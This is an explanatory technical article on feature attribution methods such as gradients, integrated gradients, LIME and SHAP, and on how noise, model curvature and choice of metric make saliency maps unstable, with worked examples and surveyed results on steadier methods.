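# Noisy data and unreliable attributions: why explanations of AI models break, and how correcting the data helps

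## What attribution methods assume about their data

An attribution is a score for how much an input feature, concept or internal component contributed to a machine-learning model's output. Input features can be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a review or the columns of a patient's record. A doctor might use attributions to see whether a diagnosis rests on the tumour or on a watermark in the scan. An auditor might check whether a model relies on a protected attribute such as sex, and a biologist might treat the highest-scoring genes as candidates for an experiment. Attribution methods make up a large part of explainable AI, the field that tries to make model decisions understandable to people, and most are applied after the model has been trained.

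Real data contain noise, which is variation that carries no information about the quantity of interest. An attribution method can calculate its formula correctly and still produce a misleading score if noise has made one of the formula's assumptions about the data false. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the main methods, argues that every method makes assumptions. Each method defines importance through choices, such as what to compare a feature with, and its scores have meaning only relative to those choices.

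### One small model, four methods

Suppose a model predicts a shop's revenue by multiplying a price $x_1$ by a quantity $x_2$, so $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$. Sarpong and Commey use the same function as their running example. At the input $(1,1)$, the output is 1. How much of that 1 comes from the price, and how much from the quantity?

The input gradient answers with partial derivatives:

$$w_i=\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigg|_{x}$$

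Each score is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computes these scores for image classifiers and displays their absolute values as an image called a saliency map. For the shop, the gradient is $(x_2,x_1)$, so both features score 1. The scores add up to 2 although the output is 1, because a gradient measures sensitivity and does not divide up the output. The gradient is also zero wherever the function is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example with one feature, where the output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero even though $x$ accounts for the whole output.

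Their remedy, integrated gradients, needs a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of the features (a black image, for instance). The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and accumulates the gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores now add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property called completeness. With the baseline $(0,0)$, price and quantity each score ½. With the baseline $(1,0)$, which means the same price but nothing sold, price scores 0 and quantity scores 1. Both results are correct, because each explains the prediction relative to a different baseline.

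LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, dispenses with derivatives. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, switch off random subsets of the features, record the model's output on each of these artificial inputs, or probes, and fit a simple model $g$ to the results:

$$\underset{g}{\arg\min}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

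Here $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros marking which features are present or absent, and $z$ is the corresponding full input. In images, an absent feature is a greyed-out patch. The weight $\pi_x$ is larger for probes closer to $x$ under some distance $D$, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated explanations. When $g$ is linear, its coefficients are the scores. The shop has four possible probes, and a linear fit with an intercept and no penalty gives each feature the score $1/(1+p)$, where $p=e^{-1/\sigma^2}$ is the weight of a probe that lacks one feature. The user sets the kernel width $\sigma$. A wide kernel gives scores near ½, matching integrated gradients with a zero baseline, and a narrow one gives scores near 1, matching the plain gradient.

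Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply them to features under the name SHAP. With $F$ for the set of all features,

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\Big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\Big]$$

The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the change in output when $i$ is added to the features already present, averaged over every order in which the features could be added. In the shop, whichever feature is added first contributes nothing and the other contributes 1, so each scores ½. Shapley values and integrated gradients can differ even with the same baseline. For the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1,x_2)$, at the input $(1,3)$ with a zero baseline, integrated gradients assign all the credit to $x_1$, while Shapley values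 split it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, call the preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

Exact Shapley values require an evaluation for every subset of features, which is generally infeasible beyond about twenty. KernelSHAP estimates them with a regression like LIME's, but with no penalty and with the weight

$$\pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

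for a probe that keeps $|z'|$ of the $M$ features. The weight is largest for probes that keep nearly all or nearly none of them. It is infinite for the full and the empty probe, which forces the fit to match the model exactly at both.

How the Shapley formula handles missing features matters a great deal for noisy data. The term $f(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known, but most models cannot run with missing entries. Lundberg and Lee define $f(S)$ as the expected output given the known features. To make the calculation practical, they treat the features as independent, so missing values can be taken from other records regardless of the known values. The two calculations give the same result only if the features are independent.

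Attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Yet LIME, KernelSHAP and the gradient are closely related. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) write all three as one weighted regression. The three methods differ mainly in which inputs they test the model on and how much weight they give each one.

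### Training examples and internal components

Attribution methods can score input features, training examples, or the internal components of a network, such as neurons. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that three research communities, each working on one of these targets, have developed the same techniques separately.

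| Technique | Input features | Training examples | Internal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change something and measure the output | Occlusion: cover part of an image with a grey square | Leave-one-out: drop an example and retrain | Causal tracing: corrupt the activations, restore one, and measure how far the output recovers |
| Take derivatives | Input gradient, integrated gradients | Influence functions: estimate the effect of dropping an example without retraining | Attribution patching: estimate the effect of replacing an activation without running each replacement |
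| Fit a linear model | LIME | Datamodels: predict the output from the list of examples in the training set | COAR: predict the output from the list of disabled components |

The three families of attribution methods share weaknesses as well as techniques. Zhang and colleagues point out that scores in all three can vary with the random seed, because the methods sample, optimise stochastically and depend on settings that have to be chosen without a firm rule. "Data" also has a broader meaning here. When researchers look for a circuit, a small set of components and connections said to carry out one behaviour, the data are the prompts used in the analysis.

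### What the formulas take for granted

*Nearby inputs should have similar explanations.* Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) explicitly require this in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, arguing that an explanation valid at a point should stay roughly constant around it. Saliency maps often fail to meet this requirement. In one of their examples, a classifier gave two almost indistinguishable photographs of a bull mastiff probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307 for the same class, but the saliency maps were strikingly different. They also ask whether an explanation should leave out erratic responses to background noise if the model itself responds that way. They answer that it depends on the purpose, since someone debugging the model needs to see the erratic responses, while someone studying the phenomenon behind the data may need an explanation that is steadier than the model.

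Some attribution methods assume that a feature with a large weight is relevant. Simonyan and colleagues start from a linear classifier, where they define a pixel's importance by the size of its weight, and extend the idea to deep networks using the gradient. For a linear model with independent features, SHAP gives $w_i(x_i-\mathbb{E}[x_i])$, the weight times the feature's distance from its average. Readers usually go further and assume that the highlighted features are statistically related to the prediction target. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) formalises this as the minimal assumption people make when offered an explanation. The inference fails for a suppressor variable, a feature unrelated to the target that a model uses to subtract noise from another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024)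 traces the problem to the assumption that features are independent. If they are, a weight shows that the model is collecting information about the target, but if they are correlated, the same weight may be there to cancel noise.

Attribution methods assume that the model behaves sensibly wherever they probe it. Suppose that the price equals the quantity in every record of the shop's books. The functions $x_1x_2$, $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ then fit the records equally well, so training gives no reason to prefer one. For the input $(1,1)$ and a zero baseline, integrated gradients and Shapley values both return $(½,½)$ for the product, $(1,0)$ for the first square and $(0,1)$ for the second. These attributions differ only because the functions behave differently off the data manifold, the region of input space where real data lie. The straight path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ stays in that region, but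 each partial derivative along it measures the effect of changing one input alone, which leaves the region. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected in 2017 that Shapley-style mixtures of input and baseline, which are very different from anything in the training data, could produce artefacts.

Attribution methods assume that one sample of data is representative. LIME samples perturbed inputs at random, KernelSHAP takes replacement values from a background set, and an analyst who ranks features across a dataset averages over whichever records it contains. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that fitting a LIME explanation introduces sources of uncertainty separate from any uncertainty in the model's prediction. The records can also be unrepresentative as a whole. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that separates newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity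 with 94% accuracy on held-out data, and found that it relied on words such as "Posting". That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. A bootstrap, which draws new datasets from the old one with replacement to see how much a result varies, would not have exposed this, because nearly every new dataset would contain the same pattern.

Attribution methods assume that records and labels are accurate. None of the formulas above accounts for uncertainty in a feature's value. If a clerk enters a blood pressure of 120 as 210, the method explains the prediction for 210. Wrong labels cause errors earlier, during training. The model learns false associations from them, and an attribution that describes the model correctly will include those associations.

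### Kinds of noise

These assumptions fail under different kinds of noise, and a correction for one kind may do nothing for another.

Measurement error, such as that from a blurred scan, a drifting sensor or a typing mistake, alters the input being explained. In the shop example, recording a quantity of 1.1 instead of 1 moves the gradient from $(1,1)$ to $(1.1,1)$, which is harmless because the function is smooth. The gradient of a deep network may change far more.

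Distractor signals are fluctuations that several features share but that are unrelated to the target. Gjølbye and colleagues describe a model that predicts epilepsy from activity in one brain region and uses an unaffected region to measure the noise the two share. Cleaner electrodes would not remove the unaffected region from the explanation, because the model does use it.

Irrelevant features carry no information about the target, alone or in combination with others. They do harm when there are many of them, because among thousands of such columns in any finite table, some will correlate with the target by chance. Wrong labels affect the explanation through the trained model or through any later step that compares outputs with labels. Sampling variation is the difference between one finite set of records, probes or prompts and another from the same source. It shrinks as the sets grow, but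 a distractor signal does not, nor do the errors from a labelling rule that is wrong in the same way every time.

### Stable, faithful and relevant

Stability is the degree to which an attribution stays the same when the data change slightly. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) used two measures to compare attributions before and after small changes to an image. Spearman rank correlation ranks the features by score in each attribution and correlates the ranks, so 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. Top-k overlap counts how many of the k highest-scoring features the two attributions share.

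Rank correlation can make an attribution method look better than it is. *A Note about* (2018), which examines how researchers compare saliency maps, took pairs of random vectors with 784 entries, one for each pixel in a small image of a handwritten digit, and set the same entries to zero in both. When half the entries were zero, the correlation exceeded 0.8, even though the remaining entries were unrelated. Integrated gradients with a black baseline can cause the same problem on digit images, because the method gives every black pixel a score of zero and these images have wide black margins.

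The local Lipschitz constant compares the change in the attribution with the change in the input and keeps the worst case within a radius $\epsilon$:

$$\hat L(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\frac{\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|}{\|x'-x\|}$$

The constant equals 1 everywhere for the gradient of the shop model. For real models, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had to search for the worst neighbour, using at most 200 evaluations per point, and only 40 for LIME and SHAP because they are slow. The search could miss the worst neighbour, so their figures are lower bounds. Where tiny changes make no sense, as with categorical records of criminal defendants, they took the maximum over real test records that lie close together. They use the constant to compare methods and don't say what value counts as good.

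None of these stability measures takes into account what the model computes. A procedure that assigns features fixed scores in alphabetical order, regardless of the model or input, achieves a rank correlation of 1, complete overlap and a Lipschitz constant of 0, even though its scores contain no information about the model.

An attribution is faithful when it agrees with what the model computes. Tests of faithfulness usually change the input and compare the resulting output with what the attribution scores predict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) sets out three measures. Infidelity is the squared gap between predicted and actual changes in output, averaged over many perturbations. Comprehensiveness is the drop in output when the top-scoring features are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only those features remain. These measures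 can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

Even a single criterion can favor different methods when the perturbations change. In the shop example, setting only the price to zero lowers the output by 1. The gradient predicts this exactly, while integrated gradients with a zero baseline predict ½. Setting both features to zero also lowers the output by 1, but now integrated gradients are exact and the gradient predicts 2. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) adds that an attribution counts as faithful only if it is tested with kinds of interventions that occurred in the model's training, a condition that matters for probes off the data manifold.

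Attribution scores can agree only modestly with the measured effects of features. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 features inside a language model with the effects of steering each feature directly. The scores correlated with the size of the effects at about 0.26 in the linear arm and 0.28 in the arm with a multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network. Both correlations were statistically significant. The signs of the scores had no detectable relation to the direction of the effects.

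A third property, statistical relevance, is a feature's dependence on the target in the data, regardless of how the model uses it. A feature can have a high faithful score without being relevant. Haufe and colleagues note that removing a suppressor variable lowers a model's accuracy, so a method can score well on the usual ablation tests by highlighting a feature that has no connection to the target. Conversely, if a model uses only one of two duplicate columns, the ignored copy is just as relevant but has a faithful score of zero. An auditor who wants to know what the model does needs a faithful attribution, but a biologist with a list of candidate genes also needs relevance, which faithfulness alone does not supply.

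Stability and faithfulness can also be incompatible. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are collinear, no ranking can be at once faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it ranks every feature without ties. Stability here refers to retraining on the same data with a new random seed, so it is related to the stability discussed above but not the same. In the paper's survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed unstable attributions.

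### Where to make the repair

Someone with an unreliable attribution can change the model, the attribution formula or the data.

Changing the model means training it differently, for example with a penalty on gradients at features known to be irrelevant, or training many models and averaging the results. Caraker and colleagues average SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models, which reduces reversals in the feature ranking to below 1% but leaves interchangeable features tied. This suits a team still choosing a model, but doesn't help a bank that has to explain why the model it already uses refused a loan.

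Changing the attribution formula can fix some problems without changing the model. Integrated gradients can credit features that matter even where the model's output is flat and the plain gradient is near zero. Shapley values computed with true conditional expectations avoid impossible combinations of features, but analysts must estimate those expectations from limited data. Neither method removes measurement errors from the input.

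A data-centric correction is a repair to the data, or to how data enter the explanation, with the explained model left as it is. It can go in four places:

- The explained input. An analyst can denoise it, or explain several versions and average the results. The danger is that a denoiser also strips out something the model responded to, in which case the explanation belongs to an input the model never received.
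- The artificial probes. LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients all evaluate the model on inputs that nobody collected, and an analyst can draw these closer to real data or give the implausible ones less weight.
- The training records. They supply KernelSHAP's replacement values and any estimate of how features correlate, and cleaning them for that purpose does not touch the model. If a team cleans the records and then trains afresh, it has a new model, and a change in the attributions may come from the model or from the explanation.
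- The examples used for the analysis. These are the images or prompts from which researchers compute a circuit or a concept direction, a vector in a model's internal activations taken to represent a concept and also used to steer the model. Researchers can filter them, reweight them or draw them again.

Some changes to an attribution method alter both its formula and the data it uses. For example, Gjølbye and colleagues use training data to convert the weights of a local linear fit into a measure of relevance. They compare the features with the fit's output rather than the true labels, because using the labels would explain the task instead of the model.

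Many such corrections are model-agnostic, a term with two meanings. Ribeiro and colleagues used it strictly, for an explainer that treats the model as a black box and needs only its outputs. More loosely, it describes any method that works with many kinds of model, even if it needs their gradients. The difference affects which models a method can explain. When Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested explanations of random forests, they could include only LIME and SHAP, because every other method in their study required gradients or activations.

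## Saliency maps of slightly altered images

Noise in a photograph is mostly measurement error. A camera sensor, a different exposure or image compression shifts the pixel values by a few levels of brightness. People rarely notice these shifts, and a good classifier usually predicts the same label despite them, but the saliency map can still change. Ghorbani and colleagues drew attention to this in a paper that circulated from 2017 and appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in July 2019. In one of their examples, a doctor uses a saliency map to decide where to take a biopsy. If a second image looks identical and the model also classifies it as malignant, but its map highlights a different spot, the doctor has no good reason to trust either map.

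### Fragility as a search problem

Ghorbani and colleagues call an interpretation fragile if someone can find an image that looks the same and keeps its label but has a substantially different map. They write this as an optimisation:

$$\underset{\delta}{\arg\max}\ D\big(I(x),\,I(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon,\quad \text{label}(x+\delta)=\text{label}(x)$$

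Here $I(x)$ is the saliency map of image $x$, $D$ measures how much two maps differ, and $\delta$ is the change to the image. The first constraint prevents any pixel value from changing by more than $\epsilon$. Each map consists of absolute scores divided by their sum, so making the whole map brighter or darker does not count as a change.

The main experiment used 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network. It tested three ways of explaining the network's predictions: the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference image and passes the differences back to the pixels.

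The baseline randomly added or subtracted $\epsilon$ at every pixel. The three deliberate searches compared with it ran for 300 steps each. The top-k search lowers the scores of the k pixels that ranked highest at the start. The mass-centre search moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and the targeted search concentrates the scores in a region chosen beforehand. The procedure keeps the image, from those produced along the way, whose map changed most while its label stayed the same.

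Many networks are built from ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The second derivative of a ReLU is zero almost everywhere, so a search for image changes that alter the gradient has no slope to follow. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore replaced the ReLUs with softplus, a smooth approximation, during the search. The resulting images also worked against the original network.

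### Random noise and deliberate changes

With random changes of 8 brightness levels (out of 255), the original and altered images shared on average less than 30% of their 1,000 highest-scoring pixels for all three attribution methods. An ImageNet photograph at the usual resolution has about 50,000 pixels, so two unrelated maps would share about 2% of their top 1,000. Random noise replaced most of the top pixels but left the maps clearly related. The paper's appendix confirms that random changes disturbed local pockets of the map but did not substantially alter its overall shape.

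The deliberate searches damaged the maps far more at the same size of change, by both rank correlation and top-1,000 overlap. The top-k and mass-centre searches scored about equally on these measures, but the mass-centre search changed the maps' appearance most. In one targeted example, the network still recognised a trailer truck while the map highlighted a cloud above it. Integrated gradients were the hardest of the three methods to disturb.

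Deliberate changes also disrupted attributions to training examples more than random changes did. Ghorbani and colleagues trained the last layer of a network to tell roses from sunflowers, then used influence functions to find the training images that mattered most for each of 200 test images. After a deliberate change of size 8, on average only two of the five most influential images stayed in the top five. Random changes of about size 10 lowered the rank correlation only to 0.8.

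The results for random changes are the better guide to the effects of camera sensor noise. The deliberate searches matter when someone wants to mislead the reader of a saliency map, and an attacker can do more than scramble the map. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) altered images so that their maps matched a chosen target map. For example, they gave a photograph of a dog the saliency map of a cat. They ran the procedure on 100 images for each of six attribution methods. The network's predicted class stayed the same for every image, and the median change in its output was on the order of 0.001.

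### Why the map moves and the score does not

For a small change $\delta$ to the image, the gradient of the class score $S$ changes by approximately

$$\nabla S(x+\delta)-\nabla S(x)\approx H\delta$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the score function curves. The score itself changes by approximately

$$S(x+\delta)-S(x)\approx\nabla S(x)\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$$

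If $\delta$ is perpendicular to the gradient, the first term is zero, leaving only the second, which shrinks with the square of $\delta$'s length. Suppose the curvature in one such direction is 100 and the image moves 0.01 in that direction. The gradient then changes by 1, but the score changes by only 0.005. A linear model has no curvature, so its gradient is the same for every image.

Images are also vulnerable because they have so many pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues show this with a single unit, $S=g(w\cdot x)$, whose gradient entries all change by the relative amount

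$$\frac{(w\cdot\delta)\,g''(w\cdot x)}{g'(w\cdot x)}$$

An attacker who gives each change the same sign as its weight makes $w\cdot\delta$ equal to $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. If $w$ has length 1 and equal entries, that sum is the square root of the number of inputs, which is about 55 for a small CIFAR-10 photograph with 3,072 values and about 388 for a full-sized photograph with 150,528. If the signs are random, most of the terms cancel, and $w\cdot\delta$ is typically about $\epsilon$ whatever the image size. This fits two of the experimental results: there is a wide gap between the effects of random and deliberate changes, and the maps are more stable for CIFAR-10.

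With a single unit, though, the ranking of pixels can't change, because all the entries in the map grow or shrink by the same factor and the normalised map stays the same. The ranking can change only if there are at least two units with different weights, so that a change in the image can alter one unit's share of the gradient relative to the other's. In such networks, the direction that disturbs the map most is generally not the one that changes the prediction most, so a search can disturb the map without changing the prediction much.

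In a ReLU network, the score function is made of flat pieces joined at kinks, so its gradient changes only at the kinks. A simple example is the maximum of two inputs, $S(x_1,x_2)=\max(x_1,x_2)$, which a network can compute as $x_2+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$. The score is 1.00 at both $(1.00,\,0.99)$ and $(0.99,\,1.00)$, but the gradient is $(1,0)$ at the first point and $(0,1)$ at the second. The inputs are 0.014 apart and the gradients 1.41 apart, a ratio of 100. If the inputs were ten times closer together, still on opposite sides of the kink, the ratio would be 1,000, so the gradient's local Lipschitz constant has no upper limit there.

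Dombrowski and colleagues describe the same effect geometrically. All inputs with the same score form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. For the maximum, the inputs with score 1 form a right-angled corner at $(1,1)$, and the two example points lie on different sides of it. Walking round the corner leaves the score unchanged but turns the gradient by 90 degrees. For networks with softplus units in place of ReLUs, they prove that the gradient, scaled to length 1 and written $h$, obeys

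$$\|h(p)-h(p_0)\|\le|\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p,p_0)\le\beta C\,d(p,p_0)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two inputs measured along the surface, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the surface's greatest curvature nearby, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. The parameter $\beta$ sets how sharply the softplus bends, and a small $\beta$ rounds off the kinks.

They therefore proposed computing the map from a copy of the network with rounded kinks, and found that this largely undid their own manipulations. In the example of the maximum, $\beta=1$ gives nearly equal gradients of about $(0.5025,\,0.4975)$ and $(0.4975,\,0.5025)$. But the rounded function returns 1.69 at both points instead of 1.00, so the map describes a different function from the one the model computes. The two functions can differ greatly. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba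 and Azizpour (2026) smoothed the units of a trained ResNet50, a standard image classifier. The maps became almost perfectly stable, but the network's accuracy dropped to 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

### Model, method or metric

The main objection to calling these maps unreliable is that the gradients are correct, as the maximum also shows. At $(1.00,\,0.99)$, raising $x_1$ by 0.005 raises the output by 0.005, while raising $x_2$ by the same amount leaves it unchanged. At $(0.99,\,1.00)$, the reverse is true. A method that returned the same scores at both points would hide this real change in how the function responds. Ghorbani and colleagues accept this, writing that the gradient correctly captures the network's sensitivity at each image and that the maps differ because the network itself is fragile.

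Even so, the choice of method affects how much of that fragility appears in the scores. With a baseline of $(0,0)$, integrated gradients give $(1.00,\,0)$ at the first point and $(0,\,1.00)$ at the second, because the straight path to each point stays on one side of the kink. Shapley values change only from $(0.505,\,0.495)$ to $(0.495,\,0.505)$, because they also include what the smaller input would contribute if the larger one were missing. All three methods describe the same function accurately, but they measure different properties of it. The measure of stability also matters, because the order of the two inputs reverses under every method, so rank correlation is −1 even for the Shapley values, which changed by only 0.01.

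In large networks, too, the stability of saliency maps depends on the combination of model and method. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) measures the sensitivity of attribution methods on several kinds of image classifier. Grad-CAM++, which uses gradients to combine a network's internal feature maps into a heat map, has a sensitivity of 0.19 on a convolutional network and 17.18 on ViT-B/16, a transformer that divides the image into patches. On another transformer, Swin-B, Grad-CAM++ is as stable as its predecessor, Grad-CAM. Attention rollout has a sensitivity of only 0.090 on ViT-B/16, but its maps are nearly flat and do not pick out any part of the image.

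Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested ordinary noise as well as worst-case changes. They added Gaussian noise to three copies of a handwritten digit and explained a convolutional network's prediction for each. The probability of the predicted class hardly changed, but the explanations varied considerably, especially those from LIME and occlusion.

Their results suggest that both the model and the explanation method contribute to the instability. In a two-dimensional test, LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier but unstable ones of a neural network. Across their experiments, methods that probe the model with altered inputs were less stable than those based on gradients. Some of LIME's variation may come from its random probes rather than from noise in the image.

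The metric is the main suspect for Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*. Top-k overlap counts only exact matches, so if every important pixel moves one place to the left, the overlap can fall close to zero although a person would see the same map. Their alternative accepts near misses. With $S_k$ for the top k pixels before the change, $T_k$ for those after it, and $N_w$ for all pixels within $w$ places of a set, vertically, horizontally or diagonally, they compute

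$$\frac{|N_w(S_k)\cap T_k|}{k}$$

and the same quantity with the two sets exchanged. They applied random sign changes to ImageNet photographs and explained a normally trained ResNet50:

| Method | Exact top-k overlap | Overlap with a tolerance of three pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.71 |

Much of the apparent damage from random noise therefore came from highlighted pixels moving a short distance. On small images of digits and clothing, even the deliberate top-k search mostly moved them by one pixel. Exact overlap after the search was near 40%, but allowing a tolerance of one pixel raised one version of the measure above 90%.

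The tolerant scores, however, have a higher chance level than the exact ones. A tolerance of three pixels puts a window of 49 pixels around each top pixel. The windows around 1,000 randomly scattered pixels would cover about 62% of a 224-by-224 photograph, so two unrelated scatters would score about 0.62. The top pixels in real maps are clustered, so their windows cover less of the image. Still, a tolerant score of 0.71 is less impressive than it looks beside an exact overlap of 0.26, for which the chance level is 0.02.

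Kamath and colleagues also asked people to compare maps from before and after a change to the image, and report that 70% of the answers agreed with the tolerant measure and 30% with exact overlap. They counted an answer as agreeing with the tolerant measure if the person saw no difference between the maps, saw a difference but could relate both to the image, or preferred the altered map. The survey supports the claim that altered maps often still look reasonable, which is weaker than the claim that they look the same.

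Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object to the way researchers choose the images they compare. Two images can look alike to a person while the network treats them differently, and a test that uses such pairs blames the attribution method for a weakness of the network. For one small photograph, random noise of at most 0.05 per pixel value made the network misclassify about half of the noisy copies, and noise of at most 0.06 made it misclassify 85%. Their definition of similar inputs therefore includes the network's output. An input $\tilde x$ is similar to $x$ if

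$$|F_y(x)-F_y(\tilde x)|\le\delta\quad\text{and}\quad\|\tilde x-x\|_2\le\rho$$

where $F_y$ is the raw score of the predicted class and $\delta$ is now a limit on how far that score may move. For each image they train a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks in which one produces images and the other tries to tell them from real ones, to supply similar inputs. They then average the distance between the attributions of the original and those of the generated images.

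To test whether the new measure depends on the explanation method and not the network, the researchers compared well-trained classifiers with deliberately undertrained ones. On chest X-rays, the two had accuracies of 94.5% and 76.5%. An older sensitivity measure ranked guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient, as the third most stable method on the well-trained classifier and the least stable on the undertrained one. The new measure ranked the methods in the same order on both classifiers, as it did for digits and small photographs.

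A consistent ranking is useful to someone choosing a method, but it does not show that the measure has separated the method's effect from the network's. The maximum function gives the same output at $(1.00,\,0.99)$ and $(0.99,\,1.00)$, so these points count as similar however small the allowed difference in output, but the function depends on a different input at each. The definition also compares raw attribution values, so a method that returns small numbers will tend to get small distances on every network, which could by itself keep the ranking constant.

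Kiourti and colleagues found signs that stability and faithfulness conflict. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, was the second most stable method but had the lowest fidelity, a measure of how well a method's scores predict the effect of removing pixels. Integrated gradients was among the less stable methods and had higher fidelity.

Sharp curvature in the model makes instability possible, the method determines how much of that curvature affects the scores, and the metric determines how large the change appears. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argued that whether instability needs to be fixed depends on the purpose of the explanation. A doctor choosing where to take a biopsy, for example, needs a result that does not depend on sensor noise.

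### Steadier methods and flatter models

Work from 2026 tries to limit the effect of curvature either in the attribution formula or in the model. On the formula side, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, follow the same kind of path from a baseline to the image as integrated gradients. At each step they divide the change in output among the pixels with the weights

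$$w_i=\frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(g_j^2/\tau)}$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient for pixel $i$ and the temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the credit spreads. They split the change in a map into a part due to the model's changed output and a part due to the changed weights. Their upper bound on the second part shrinks in proportion to $1/\tau$, while their bound on the first does not depend on $\tau$.

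For the maximum, the temperature they recommend for images, $\tau=3$, gives about $(0.58,\,0.42)$ at one point and $(0.42,\,0.58)$ at the other, a much smaller jump than with integrated gradients. As $\tau$ grows, both results approach $(0.5,\,0.5)$, as they would for any other function with two inputs and the same total change in output. In that limit, the attributions would be perfectly stable but would no longer show which input matters.

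On ResNet101, a deeper relative of ResNet50, the worst-case change in the map was about 116 times smaller than that of the next best method. Part of this gap probably comes from the scale of the scores, which are small because the weights are positive and sum to 1 across all the pixels. The advantage is about twelvefold on a measure that adjusts for this. The method only matched the strongest alternatives on tests of faithfulness, and Myana and colleagues warn that stability does not guarantee faithfulness.

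Other researchers reduce the curvature of the model during training. One way is adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered to mislead it. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, found that it made maps more stable under Gaussian noise but worsened a measure that divides the change in the map by the change in the network's output, where lower is better. For the gradient on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, that measure rose from 11.03 to 13.12. Blurring the network's internal feature maps during adversarial training lowered it to 11.77. Part of the rise may come from the measure itself, since adversarial training makes the outputs change less, which increases the ratio. Accuracy also fell. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it dropped from 96.3% to 70.8% with adversarial training alone, and to 66.6% with blurring.

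Mehrpanah and colleagues found a method that takes less compute, which is to train with a larger learning rate. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the network's weights. Large steps overshoot narrow valleys in the training loss, so training tends to end in flatter regions, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. Because the network multiplies inputs by weights, low sensitivity to the weights also limits sensitivity to the inputs. They prove a version of this link for training close to convergence, assuming a smooth loss and a condition on how signals pass through the layers.

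In experiments on ImageNette, the average worst-case change in the gradient's direction fell from 0.61 to 0.10 for ResNet50 and from 0.11 to 0.07 for ViT-B/16, though results varied widely, especially for ResNet50. The scale runs to about 2 and measures only direction, so a method can't score well just by returning small numbers. Accuracy rose from 77% to 83% for ResNet50 and from 67% to 73% for ViT-B/16. An explicit penalty during training gave similar stability and slightly higher accuracy but took about four times as much computation.

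Larger learning rates often do not stabilize maps made from a transformer's attention weights, which show how strongly each part of the image draws on the others. Attention weights must sum to 1, and larger learning rates let them concentrate on fewer places, so a small change in the image can shift more of the total at once. When the researchers removed the sum-to-1 requirement and chose a suitable activation function, larger learning rates made these maps more stable too.

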